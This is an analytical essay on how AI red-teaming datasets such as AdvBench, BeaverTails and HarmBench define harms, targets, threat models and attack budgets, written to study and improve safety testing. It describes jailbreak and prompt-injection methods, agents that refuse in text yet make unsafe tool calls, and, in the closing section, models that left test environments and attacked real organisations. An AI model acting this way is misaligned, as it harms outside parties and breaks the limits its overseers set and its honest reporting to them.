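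*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected a dataset of 38,961 attacks on its own models. The attackers were 324 crowdworkers in the US, most of them from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Their task was to talk to an AI assistant and "to get it to say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". They received a short list of example topics and were told to be creative, avoid obvious profanity, stick to one topic per conversation, and write down beforehand how they meant to attack. After each message they saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one.

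Ganguli and colleagues deliberately didn't define "harmful", which they considered too complex and subjective, so the crowdworkers decided which harms to look for. About 50 people produced some 80% of the attacks, so a small group made most of these choices. Workers could also avoid topics they found distressing, which may have kept some of the worst subjects out of the data. Nobody tried to make the models write malicious code, although the models had learned some programming. The researchers could have suggested it in the instructions, but preferred to leave room for creativity.

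They then tested whether people agreed on what counted as a success. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations and rated the attack from 0 to 4, as the attacker had done. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance. Kappa was 0.32 for the attacker and the three reviewers together. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. They call this "poor to fair agreement". A definition of harm might have improved agreement, but no group of reviewers was given one, so the researchers couldn't measure its effect.

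Anthropic defined its harm categories after collecting the conversations. Its researchers compiled 20 topic tags, such as "hate speech & offensive language", from two earlier taxonomies, companies' content moderation rules, and their own reading of the 100 most harmful conversations. Reviewers then gave each conversation up to two tags. They often resorted to "Other", which Ganguli and colleagues took as a sign that no fixed list is likely to be complete.

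A year later, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) at Peking University built *BeaverTails* largely from the opening questions of Anthropic's conversations, adding some from a Chinese safety dataset. A language model answered the questions, and about 70 paid annotators then checked every question and answer against 14 categories of harm. The first release has 30,207 labelled pairs, and a larger one has about 334,000 labels for roughly 100,000 distinct pairs.

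The team named three earlier works, one of them Anthropic's, as the main inspiration for the categories. At least eight of the 14 names closely resemble Anthropic's tags, including unusual ones like "Non-Violent Unethical Behavior" and "Animal Abuse". Some of the labels Anthropic devised to describe its crowdworkers' attacks thus became a standard for deciding whether an answer is safe.

Ji and colleagues define each category in a short paragraph, which is more than most dataset makers do, but the annotators worked from a longer guide that doesn't fully match these definitions. The published definition of the violence category covers physical harm, threats, incitement, and help with violent or illegal acts. The guide also includes encouraging users to join demonstrations. The published definition of "Controversial Topics, Politics" covers divisive subjects that could cause harm if handled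 disrespectfully. In the guide, a safe answer stays neutral and presents both sides, and eating dog meat is one of the subjects. Both documents are in the paper's appendices, but a researcher who copies only the 14 category names will miss these details.

Even with categories, the annotators at first disagreed with the research team about which answers were harmful. The team rejected every batch of labels for two weeks, then had annotators consider each of the 14 categories before ranking the answers. Over two months, agreement with the researchers rose from 60–70% to around 90%. Because the researchers' own judgments were the standard, the increase shows that annotators can learn a team's view of harm, but not that the view is widely shared. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators had similar cultural backgrounds, that the categories overlap, and that some harms may be missing.

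### From 50 instructions to four companies' policies

AdvBench began as test material for an automated attack. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) wrote 100 harmful statements and 50 harmful instructions themselves. They then repeatedly showed an "uncensored" language model five of these and asked for ten more. According to the survey *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), this produced 500 statements and 500 instructions on subjects such as profanity, violence, threats, misinformation and cybercrime. Later updates brought the totals to 574 statements and 520 instructions.

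The harms in what became one of the field's standard tests thus came from a handful of researchers and a model without safety training. The researchers' description of how they built the test gives examples but no defined categories. One of the ten statements they print is "Nobody is above the law, except for the President", which could be read as misinformation, political extremism or a bitter joke. Other researchers later sorted the test's instructions into eight categories of their own.

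The method also affected how much each harm counts. *LJ-Bench* (2026) reports that more than 20 of AdvBench's questions are about bombs, some of them nearly identical. An ordinary attack success rate weights every prompt equally, so a harm with 20 prompts counts 20 times as much as a harm with one. Nobody seems to have chosen to give bombs this much weight. The repetition probably arose because a model given a few examples tends to produce similar ones.

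*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) was a deliberate attempt to do better, and two of AdvBench's authors took part in it. The team began with the rules that four AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI) set for users of their models, and had GPT-4 condense them into one summary. Guided by this summary, several team members wrote requests by hand that they thought would violate laws or widely held norms. The final 510 behaviours, 110 of which include an image, fall into seven categories: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright, misinformation, harassment, other illegal activities, and "general harm".

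Company policies are a sensible source of harm categories. The companies that run the models are the closest equivalent to a penetration tester's client, and their policies exist before anyone writes a prompt. But companies also use these policies to protect themselves. Mazeika and colleagues cite lawsuits against AI companies as one reason for their choice of categories, and copyright, a major legal concern for these companies, makes up almost a fifth of their dataset.

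The authors also removed or changed requests that many people might make for innocent reasons, such as a question that biology students would ask. They wanted a good share of the tasks to be ones a search engine can't do. To check this, one of the authors spent ten minutes on Google with 20 requests from each of several datasets. Google was enough for half of the AdvBench sample, but for none of the HarmBench requests that came with background material.

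HarmBench's overall standard for including a behaviour was that "most reasonable people" wouldn't want a public model to engage in it. No survey was done to check this, and the participant who deleted all the copyright prompts presumably disagreed that they met the standard. HarmBench's categories have lists of topics but no definitions, though the paper gives eight written criteria for deciding whether an answer counts as an instance of the behaviour.

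| Dataset | Who chose the harms | Source of the categories | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data (2022) | 324 crowdworkers, one attack at a time | Earlier taxonomies, moderation rules and the conversations themselves, after collection | "Harmful", on purpose |
| AdvBench (2023) | The authors and a language model that imitated their examples | None at first; others added categories later | What makes a statement or an instruction harmful |
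| BeaverTails (2023) | Anthropic's crowdworkers for most questions, the Peking team for the categories | Earlier research, including Anthropic's | Where one category ends and the next begins |
| HarmBench (2024) | Several of the authors | Four companies' policies and research on misuse | The seven categories, and who "most reasonable people" are |

The rude poem about Dave's garden gnomes would have been judged differently for each dataset. One of Anthropic's crowdworkers could have decided for herself whether it was a success. AdvBench's original scoring method, as Mazeika and colleagues describe it, mainly detects refusals, so the poem would probably have counted as harmful just because the model wrote it. A BeaverTails annotator would have had to decide whether it was offensive. Under HarmBench's criteria, it would probably not have counted, because very short instances are excluded and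 only one line is about Dave.

### When the definitions were written

The second premise is too strong, although AdvBench fits it best. Ganguli and colleagues published their instructions and a long questionnaire about their data, Ji and colleagues published 14 definitions and a guide for annotators, and Mazeika and colleagues published their criteria for success. Each group's documents contain much of what a written scope for its dataset would include.

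All three teams made some of these decisions after work had begun. Anthropic added its tags after the attacks. The Peking team reorganised its annotation after two weeks of rejected labels. The HarmBench team developed its criteria over several months, adding or changing points when it found answers that the earlier version didn't cover. It also revised the seven categories after using an earlier set to divide the behaviours into two groups. A penetration tester who revised the goals of a test this way would need the client's signature each time.

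There was also no client to sign the scope. Ganguli and colleagues interviewed outside professionals, but mainly about how to protect the crowdworkers from distressing material. They wrote that they had worked in isolation and would have benefited from a community effort to settle some basic questions, including what makes an attack successful. Datasets often come with some of the contents of a written scope, but their creators write these themselves, often during or after the work.

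Defining harms late can have advantages. If the Peking team had been unable to change its first annotation procedure, it would have kept one that produced largely unusable rankings. The HarmBench criteria are probably better because they were tested against real answers. A rule that makers must define all harms before collecting any prompts would therefore need an exception for a pilot phase, or a procedure for making and recording changes like the one in the hospital's agreement.

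### Old categories in newer work

Later datasets borrowed heavily from these four. Of the 100 harmful behaviours in *JailbreakBench* (2024), 18 come from AdvBench, 27 come from HarmBench and the competition data that preceded it, and 55 are new. Researchers still test on the old collections. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on getting models to offer constructive alternatives instead of flat refusals, uses AdvBench, BeaverTails and JailbreakBench, among others.

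*Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) uses BeaverTails and HEx-PHI, a set of 330 prompts in 11 categories. HEx-PHI has categories for political campaigning and tailored financial advice, while BeaverTails has one for cruelty to animals. A model that confidently advises a user on which shares to buy would fail a prompt in HEx-PHI but might pass in BeaverTails.

Some makers now explain their choices more openly. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) compares its categories with the policies of five companies. It also uses an unusually practical criterion, that the harms should be serious but not so dangerous that researchers would hesitate to publish a model's answers. This makes sense for a dataset meant to be shared, but it means that a good score is no evidence of how a model handles the most dangerous requests, because the dataset deliberately excludes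 them.

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) describes BAD-ACTS, a dataset about AI agents that can take actions as well as write text. The researchers started from a taxonomy and asked two language models to propose harmful actions for each part of it. They reviewed every proposal by hand and extended the taxonomy when one didn't fit. This method combines fixed and emerging categories, as Ganguli and colleagues suggested in 2022. It finds some harms that the original taxonomy missed, but only those that a language model proposes, and the researchers still decided which proposals were good enough to keep.

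*LJ-Bench* takes its categories mainly from US law, and also from Canadian, Chinese and United Nations frameworks. It reports that this approach turned up several kinds of crime missing from all earlier datasets. The law depends less on a dataset's builders than any of the other sources do, because legislators wrote it beforehand for other purposes and anyone can look it up. The builders still have to choose which countries' laws to use, and a list of crimes leaves out harms that are legal. BeaverTails, for example, asks annotators to watch for ways of deceiving one's parents that break no law.

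## The target and threat model of a dataset

The third premise in the argument for a written scope is that the elements of a penetration test's scope have counterparts in a dataset. The hospital's agreement named its target as release 4.2 of the portal at two internet addresses, and named two attackers. Dataset makers can't name a target this precisely, because other people will run the prompts on systems that don't exist yet. They can name an attacker, although a list of prompts imitates some attackers much better than others.

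### Why "the model" is too vague

Suppose a researcher runs 100 prompts and reports that "the model" gave 12 harmful answers. People rarely use a model by itself. A company chooses a version and writes a system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message. The company may also add filters that block certain questions or answers, retrieval (a search function that fetches documents for the model to read), tools such as a calendar or an email account, and a memory of earlier conversations. The answers also depend on the language of the conversation and the sampling settings, which control how much chance affects the choice of each word. Changing any of these may change the number of harmful answers.

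The system prompt alone can make a large difference to how often a model misuses its tools. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models from leading developers access to simulated tools, such as one for looking up patient records, and tried to get the models to misuse them. They ran each request with a neutral system prompt, one that added a warning to check for authorisation first, and one that encouraged the model to use its tools. The share of runs without a forbidden action varied between the three prompts by 21 percentage points for the least affected model and 57 for the most affected.

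Chance also affects test results. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models switched between refusing and complying on 19.4% of prompts at a fairly random sampling setting and on 7.8% at the least random setting. Testing each prompt only once misclassified 7.6% of the prompts, so a gap of two or three points between models tested once per prompt may be due to chance.

Microsoft's AI red team tested the company's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English after safety training in English only. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) reports that refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. It is unclear whether they also carry over to languages with much less training data.

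MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, sets strict rules in *AILuminate* (2025), the report on its safety benchmark for chatbots. Developers who advertise a result may not change the system prompt, the model's weights (its learned parameters) or its safety features. A developer who adds a new system prompt must present the system as untested. A swing of 57 points justifies this rule, even for a change of one line.

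### One dataset, many targets

Dataset makers have no list of targets like a penetration tester's, but computer security has an established way of describing a target without naming a particular product. ISO/IEC 15408, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, uses two kinds of document. A "protection profile", typically written by users, sets out the threats, assumptions and requirements for a class of products, such as firewalls. A "security target", written by the vendor, describes one product and its boundaries.

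A similar division would work for datasets. The makers would name a class of systems and the conditions under which a result is valid, and each person who runs the dataset would record the exact system. For an invented dataset about chatbots, it might look like this:

| Part of the target | What the dataset's scope states | What the tester records |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Any general-purpose chatbot | Exact version and date of the test |
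| System prompt | The operator's own, unchanged | Its full text, or that the operator keeps it secret |
| Filters | On, as for ordinary customers | Which filters, and how many prompts they blocked |
| Retrieval | Off | How the tester turned it off |
| Tools | None | That the system had none |
| Memory | Empty before each prompt | How the tester cleared it |
| Language | English | Any answers in another language |
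| Sampling settings | The operator's defaults, five runs per prompt | The settings, if known, and all five answers |

Each condition makes the result more definite but limits it to fewer systems. For example, a result obtained with the filters on describes a product that customers can use, but not how the model would behave in another company's product without those filters.

Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) came close to writing such a scope in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*. Their benchmark covers general-purpose chat systems without added filters, used by an adult chatting in English in Western Europe or North America. They state that it doesn't evaluate models "in general", because the same model may behave differently, and need different safeguards, depending on who uses it and where. A good result doesn't automatically extend to therapy, education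 or financial advice. *BetterBench* (2024), a set of recommendations for benchmark makers, uses this description as a model for others.

Defining a dataset's target as a class of systems is only useful if the people who reuse the dataset check that their own system belongs to that class. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of bodies from nine countries and the EU, recommends a similar check. Before running someone else's benchmark, people should write down what they want to measure and what they exclude, inspect some of the questions by hand, and consider whether the format matches the intended use. The guidance explicitly excludes red-team testing and agents, but this advice does not depend on the kind of benchmark.

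### A chatbot dataset on an agent that sends email

Suppose someone runs the invented chatbot dataset on an agent, a model that can act through tools, and the agent can read and send the user's email. One prompt is "Write to Dave's boss and say Dave has been stealing from the till," and the accusation is false. A chatbot can at worst write the letter, which the user would still have to send. The agent can send it and then answer "Done!", and a judge who sees only that answer will find nothing harmful in it.

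The agent might even refuse in words and send the email anyway. Cartagena and Teixeira found 219 cases in which a model's text refused the forbidden action while the model attempted it, although the system prompt had told it to check for authorisation first. All six models did this at least once.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured how often a refusal in chat fails to carry over to actions. They gave five models matched versions of the same harmful requests, first as plain chat and then with tools for tasks such as changing a student's grade or wiring money. Their measure covers only the requests that a model refused in chat:

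divergence = requests refused in chat but met with an unsafe tool call ÷ all requests refused in chat.

Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat. When it had tools, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289, or 52%. Command R7B had the lowest rate of any model, 10%, but it seldom used its tools, and every call it made in response to a harmful request was unsafe.

The tools may not account for the whole difference, because the versions with tools also told the model which tool to use. The five models are far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, but Cartagena and Teixeira saw the same kind of failure in stronger models. Gupta and colleagues specify their target unusually well. They define an "agent" as a standard model with a set of tools but no planning software, notepad or memory, so their figures don't cover an assistant that remembers last week's emails.

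The chatbot dataset would also miss risks that don't start with the user. An email agent reads messages from strangers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a scammer who sends a user an email containing hidden instructions for the assistant that summarises their inbox. The user never types anything harmful, so a list of user prompts can't represent this attack.

The scope in the table allows no tools, so it excludes the email agent. Someone could still run the prompts on the agent, but should present the result as one about its written answers. MLCommons also treats agents separately, and a dedicated group is developing a new standard for their reliability, according to its article *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. Dataset makers should define the class of target systems by what a system can receive and do. The word "chatbot" alone wouldn't be enough to exclude the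 agent, since a company can add an email tool to its chatbot without renaming it.

### The parts of a threat model

For the email agent, the threat model might describe a scammer who wants a company's customer list (aim), knows that the staff use an AI assistant (knowledge), can send them email but can't log in (access), and has one afternoon (resources). If the scammer also had a valid login, the testers would need different prompts.

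*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* uses "threat model" more narrowly, for the risks that an exercise tests, while CSET uses it more broadly, to include the AI system, its vulnerabilities and the possible consequences.

Microsoft's red team also takes a broad view. It tested more than 100 AI products in over 80 operations and developed an ontology, a scheme for describing how a system can fail. Bullwinkel and colleagues apply the ontology's five components to several cases, including one in which team members played people in distress to see how a chatbot would respond. The last column of this table addresses whether a dataset's makers could specify each component before collecting prompts.

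| Component | Meaning | The distressed user | Could dataset makers specify it in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test | A chatbot | Yes, as a class |
| Actor | The person whom the testers imitate | Someone who has lost a loved one, for example, or talks of self-harm | Yes |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages, methods and exact steps of the attack | Role-play over many messages | Yes, as a list of permitted attacks |
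| Weakness | The flaw that makes the failure possible | Poor safety training | No, since testing has to reveal it |
| Impact | The resulting harm | Possible damage to the user's mental health | Yes, as definitions of harm |

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with the impact and working backwards to the ways someone could cause it. Teams that start from a favourite attack are less likely to find something that matters outside the laboratory. This is also good advice for dataset makers, especially those who see red teaming as an endless search for prompts that make a model fail.

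A written scope needs to describe the actor in more detail than the ontology requires. The ontology has no separate entries for the actor's knowledge or resources, so an "adversarial user" could be a schoolboy or a foreign intelligence service. The security vocabulary also fits some cases badly. Microsoft lists the distressed user's conversations under "defense evasion", but a grieving person isn't trying to evade anything. The label presumably refers to the testers, who were pretending to be someone else.

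Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red teaming from safety benchmarking. Their team looks for new kinds of harm in particular products, while other teams at Microsoft run standard datasets, which measure harms that people already recognise. The ontology has therefore proved useful for testing particular products, and using it for a dataset extends it beyond the work Microsoft designed it for.

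### The threat model in a tool

In a survey of 23 red-teaming tools, CSET argues that testers who never write down a threat model still adopt one when they choose their software. Of these tools, 18 can run tests on a model directly, and five only assist testers, for instance by generating prompts. CSET compares the choice to a bank hiring people to break into its vault. The bank gives them lockpicks if it fears burglars, or files on its staff if it fears someone who could talk their way in. A team with only lockpicks won't find out whether an employee would open the vault for a stranger.

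According to CSET, the threat model limits the scope of an evaluation by determining which tests are allowed. It also determines which behaviour counts as harmful. For example, a tool that tries to trick an office assistant into emailing company secrets doesn't show whether the assistant might destroy the company's files while working for an honest employee.

CSET claims that every tool has a threat model built in. The claim is most convincing for tools with a fixed set of prompts, such as Nvidia's Garak, which centres on prompt injection, attacks that make a model disregard its earlier instructions. It is less convincing for Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, which provides the software for running tests and leaves the prompts to the tester. But even flexible tools have limits. More than half of the 18 tools that run tests use AI to score answers, and CSET found none with explicit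 support for human scorers, so a team that wanted a lawyer to check a chatbot's legal advice would have to arrange that itself. CSET found the tools through contacts in the field, and other tools may differ.

Like the tools with fixed prompts, a dataset assumes a certain kind of user, because anyone who writes a prompt has to imagine someone typing it. HarmBench, for example, tries to leave out requests with likely innocent motives, so its imagined user is seldom a curious student, whether or not this was intended as a threat model. Writing the threat model down would let other people see an assumption the dataset already contains.

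### One question, three users

A model asked "How do I get into a phone if I don't know the passcode?" might answer that one can usually reset the phone, which erases everything on it. A professional thief already knows this. A curious teenager who has borrowed his sister's phone may try it and wipe her photos. A user who has forgotten her own passcode gets the help she needs.

The judge's task depends on whether the dataset's makers had the thief, the teenager or the ordinary user in mind. For the thief, only specialist details should count as a harmful answer. For the teenager, general information without a warning might count. For the ordinary user, the judge should look for refusals. With the same prompts and answers, a different threat model could change the number of harmful answers from 12 out of 100 to 5 or 30.

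The question doesn't reveal who typed it, and Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge that intent can't always be inferred from a prompt. Dataset makers can add context to the prompt, though this makes it less realistic because few thieves say that they are thieves, or they can describe the user in the scope and in the judge's instructions. AILuminate's prompts are written in the voices of imagined users. Some of these users are naive and ask outright, while others know a little about AI safety and offer an excuse, such as being a researcher.

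### Harm without an attacker

Some critics think red-teamers have borrowed too narrow a view from security, because testers who look only for attackers will miss the harm a system does to people who use it as intended. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to ask whether a system could work against people's interests, as well as whether someone can break it. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) asks whose interests the testing protects and who gets to define problematic behaviour. NIST has moved in this direction with ARIA, a programme that studies "the combined system of models and people" rather than the model alone.

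A threat model doesn't require an attacker, however. Microsoft's "actor" can be benign, as in two of the five cases Bullwinkel and colleagues describe. One involves the distressed user, and the other an average user who asks for pictures of secretaries and bosses and may receive stereotypes. They think harmful content is probably worse when it reaches someone who wasn't trying to get it. One of CSET's examples is a chatbot that gives false legal advice to people who may know little about law or AI. Even in computer security, the Controlled Access Protection Profile assumes users who aren't hostile. It covers careless or casual breaches and isn't meant for determined, well-funded attackers.

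So the objection is wrong about the concept but fair about much of the practice. Vidgen and colleagues included a typical adult user as well as malicious and vulnerable ones. AILuminate, the next major version of the benchmark, dropped the typical adult and kept only the two kinds of user it calls "malicious or vulnerable". The earlier benchmark had harmless prompts that could have shown whether models refuse too much, but the team lacked the resources to assess the answers.

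A threat model that covers only users, good or bad, can also miss harm to other people. Dave, for example, never uses the agent that accuses him of theft. Vidgen and colleagues planned to consider bystanders and victims' relatives in later work. A written scope could list these groups among the people harmed, but someone would still have to think of them. The practitioners Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed mostly considered people in general.

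### Attackers who adapt

A fixed list of prompts cannot simulate an attacker who changes a failed prompt and tries again, or who builds on something the model said. AILuminate acknowledges that none of its imagined users is an expert who adapts, and that such an expert would get "a substantially higher unsafe rate". In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval used an automated method to refine its prompts, raising their effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

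Dataset makers can add known attacks to their dataset, and this changes the results. In tests by MLCommons, none of 39 models scored as well under jailbreak attacks as on the ordinary safety benchmark. But known attacks are ones that worked earlier, often on other systems, and PRISM Eval found that attacks that succeeded against one system were often less effective against others. A model may therefore do well on the dataset because it differs from the models the attacks were developed on, or because its developer has since blocked those attacks.

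A fixed list tests every model with the same prompts. A single success reveals a weakness, even if a more skilled attacker would have tried more, but if every prompt fails, the result shows only that the model resisted those prompts. The threat model of such a dataset should therefore cover people who ask once and accept the answer, including many ordinary users and unskilled wrongdoers, and exclude persistent experts.

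Dataset makers who want to imitate an expert attacker would have to publish a procedure for producing attacks instead of a list of them, and limit the number of attempts. The result could then be an estimate of the cost of breaking a model's safeguards, which the research organisation FAR.AI uses to rank models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

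## Permitted attacks and exit criteria

Permissions in a penetration test are meant to prevent damage and make the result interpretable. The hospital's rule against overloading the live portal protects patients who need it that night. Readers can see from the ban on deceiving staff which attacks the testers never tried.

Interpretable results matter as much for a dataset of chat prompts as for a penetration test. Preventing damage matters less, since a request for a poem can't crash anything, but a team still has to consider the model's owner, its own members and any dangerous text it collects. Once the model can act through tools, damage becomes a serious concern again.

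### The attack budget

To interpret a success rate, a reader has to know the attack budget, which is the number of attempts, conversation turns and other resources the attacker was allowed per test case. A chatbot dataset's scope might allow ten attempts at each harmful request, up to five user messages per attempt, and the use of an ordinary paid account, but prohibit automated rewording. It would also list the permitted classes of attack, such as role-play or false claims of expertise.

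Each part of the budget changes which attackers the result applies to. A limit of one message excludes anyone who works up to a request gradually. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite research by Singhania and colleagues in which certain models were 71% more vulnerable after a five-turn exchange in English. Automation matters because a program can try thousands of wordings overnight, while a person might manage thirty. Someone limited to a chat window can change only the words they send, but a developer can usually also change the system prompt, and someone who has downloaded a model's weights can alter the model itself.

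A dataset's written scope should limit the number of attempts, both for the people who write the prompts and for those who later run them. If a writer tries 50 wordings on a model and keeps the one that worked, the published prompt looks like a single attempt. Its success on that model is partly a result of the selection, and a reader can't correct for this without knowing about the other 49. The makers should therefore record how many attempts they discarded.

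### The chance of at least one success

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. It follows that

chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p* = 5%, the chance of at least one success in *k* = 10 attempts is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The chance rises to about 51% with 14 attempts and 99.4% with 100. A model that looks fairly safe against people who ask once may therefore be nearly certain to fail against someone who keeps trying.

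Some practitioners told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that they had seen attacks work once and then fail when repeated, which the formula may also explain. If a writer succeeds on the ninth try with a prompt that works 5% of the time and adds it to the dataset, that prompt will still fail 19 times out of 20.

Real attempts are rarely independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. Suppose the 5% is an average over 100 requests, where five always succeed and the other 95 never do. Ten attempts at each request will produce harmful answers to only those five. If half the requests succeed 10% of the time and the other half never succeed, ten attempts at each will produce a harmful answer to about 33% of the requests, which is also less than the formula predicts from the average.

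An attacker who learns from failures does better than the formula predicts. Five independent attempts, each with an 8% chance of success, have a 34% chance of succeeding at least once, whereas PRISM Eval's method of refining prompts raised the success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. But a provider may notice the repeated attempts and close the account. Measuring the success rate after one, five and ten attempts is therefore better than calculating the later figures from the first.

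The judge's mistakes also accumulate. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of a hundred harmless answers to the same request. One practitioner found that an automated judge could give different scores for the same prompt. A scope with a large attack budget should therefore require someone to check the apparent successes.

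### Permission to test commercial models

Dataset makers usually have no client to authorise an attack, but the owners of the commercial models they test set terms of use. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, customers may not use its services for "unsolicited safety testing" or for "circumventing our safeguards". OpenAI can make exceptions for particular partners, and customers who break the rules may lose access. However, the part about training other models permits research, model evaluation and benchmarking. The policies could therefore be read as either allowing or forbidding a researcher to run a published list of harmful requests without asking OpenAI.

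Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits deliberately bypassing its models' safeguards, for example by jailbreaking, without the company's prior authorisation. Anthropic can suspend or close the accounts of people who break this rule. It also runs programmes that let users in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards.

Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. All five prohibited abuse of the platform, which often included breaching a model's guardrails. Davidson and colleagues conclude that independent research on breaching guardrails would be prohibited, however important it is. This is too strong for providers that can authorise such work. But having to ask permission still restricts independent research, though less than a ban does, because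 it gives a company some control over research that might embarrass it.

Red-teamers can lose access to the model they are testing. One of the practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed belonged to a laboratory that OpenAI had banned from its API. OpenAI had flagged the laboratory for violating its terms because its study involved generating and evaluating harmful content. One case among 22 interviewees doesn't show how common such bans are, but losing access halfway through collecting a dataset could ruin it.

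A red team may need permission from companies other than the target's owner. If it uses one commercial model to write prompts, attacks a second and uses a third to judge the answers, it is subject to three sets of terms, much as the hospital's testers also needed the cloud company's permission.

A safe harbour would make such permission more general. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) defines it as legal protection for good-faith researchers who follow either rules of engagement agreed in advance or a policy for reporting flaws. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief on the same work, none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which also published the proposal, notes that existing protections covered security research but not safety research. A researcher might therefore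 have been protected when looking for a way to steal customers' data, but not when testing whether a chatbot would encourage self-harm.

HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, has since introduced a voluntary safe harbour for AI research. Organisations that adopt it promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers, to exempt them from some restrictive terms, and to support them if others pursue claims. The protection covers only systems that the organisation owns or controls. HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that the US Justice Department's 2022 policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. HackerOne has a commercial interest in more testing, but this legal gap is plausible. CyberScoop also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside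 testing, and that OpenAI selects its own network of red-teamers.

An exception from OpenAI covers only the approved partner, use and conditions, so anyone who later runs a published dataset on OpenAI's models may need a new one. OpenAI also forbids using its models' outputs to train competing models, even if the outputs came from an evaluation and someone else does the training. A team that publishes its prompts together with the models' answers therefore has to consider what other people will do with them.

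### Testers and dangerous answers

Sinha and colleagues compare the risks for AI red-teamers to those for content moderators, and recommend reducing red-teamers' exposure to disturbing material and providing recovery services. A written scope could let testers decline certain subjects, limit how many hours a day they spend reading answers, and name someone they can talk to. Because these rules also affect the results, the scope should record any subject that every tester declines.

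Testers may also come across illegal material, such as sexual images of children. PTES tells penetration testers to notify the police first and the client second, and to take no instructions from the client about it. A dataset team needs an equivalent rule before it starts, especially if its most junior members read the answers.

Dangerous answers are harder to handle. Penetration testers can prove access to data without opening it. Similarly, a red team could record that a model had begun to give instructions for a weapon, and delete the rest. But one practitioner pointed out that a model asked how to build a bomb may give an inaccurate or fictional answer, and only someone who knows the subject and reads the whole answer can tell. If the team keeps nothing, nobody can check the judge's decision later.

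One compromise would be to store the full answers encrypted, let two or three people read them, delete them on a fixed date, and publish only the scores. Outsiders would have to trust those readers, which may be acceptable for the most dangerous subjects. A dataset that avoids those subjects, as StrongREJECT does, doesn't have the problem.

### Models that left their test environment

During cybersecurity tests in 2026, several of Anthropic's models broke into the systems of real organisations. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target's computer and find a hidden piece of information. The models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic adds to its released products, because the tests were meant to measure the models' capabilities.

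On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. This prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic examined 141,006 runs and on 30 July described three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company, then stopped when it identified the company as real.

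Anthropic added a fourth incident in September, from a set of runs that the first review had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January after it was unable to abort its task. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases of similar severity.

In all four incidents, the prompt stated that the model had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, and thought a clear scope in the prompt would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

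By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. To test this, it restarted the models from points within the original runs and altered what they saw. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, so a written boundary would probably have helped for that model. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour when the signs that it was on the real internet became clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

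Anthropic also built simulated tests, including an exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the stated scope. Of the models tested, Mythos 5 was the most willing to act against out-of-scope systems or leave its test environment. In a simulated version of the exercise, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautions that the models may behave differently on the real internet. Even a 30% rate is too high to rely on written instructions alone.

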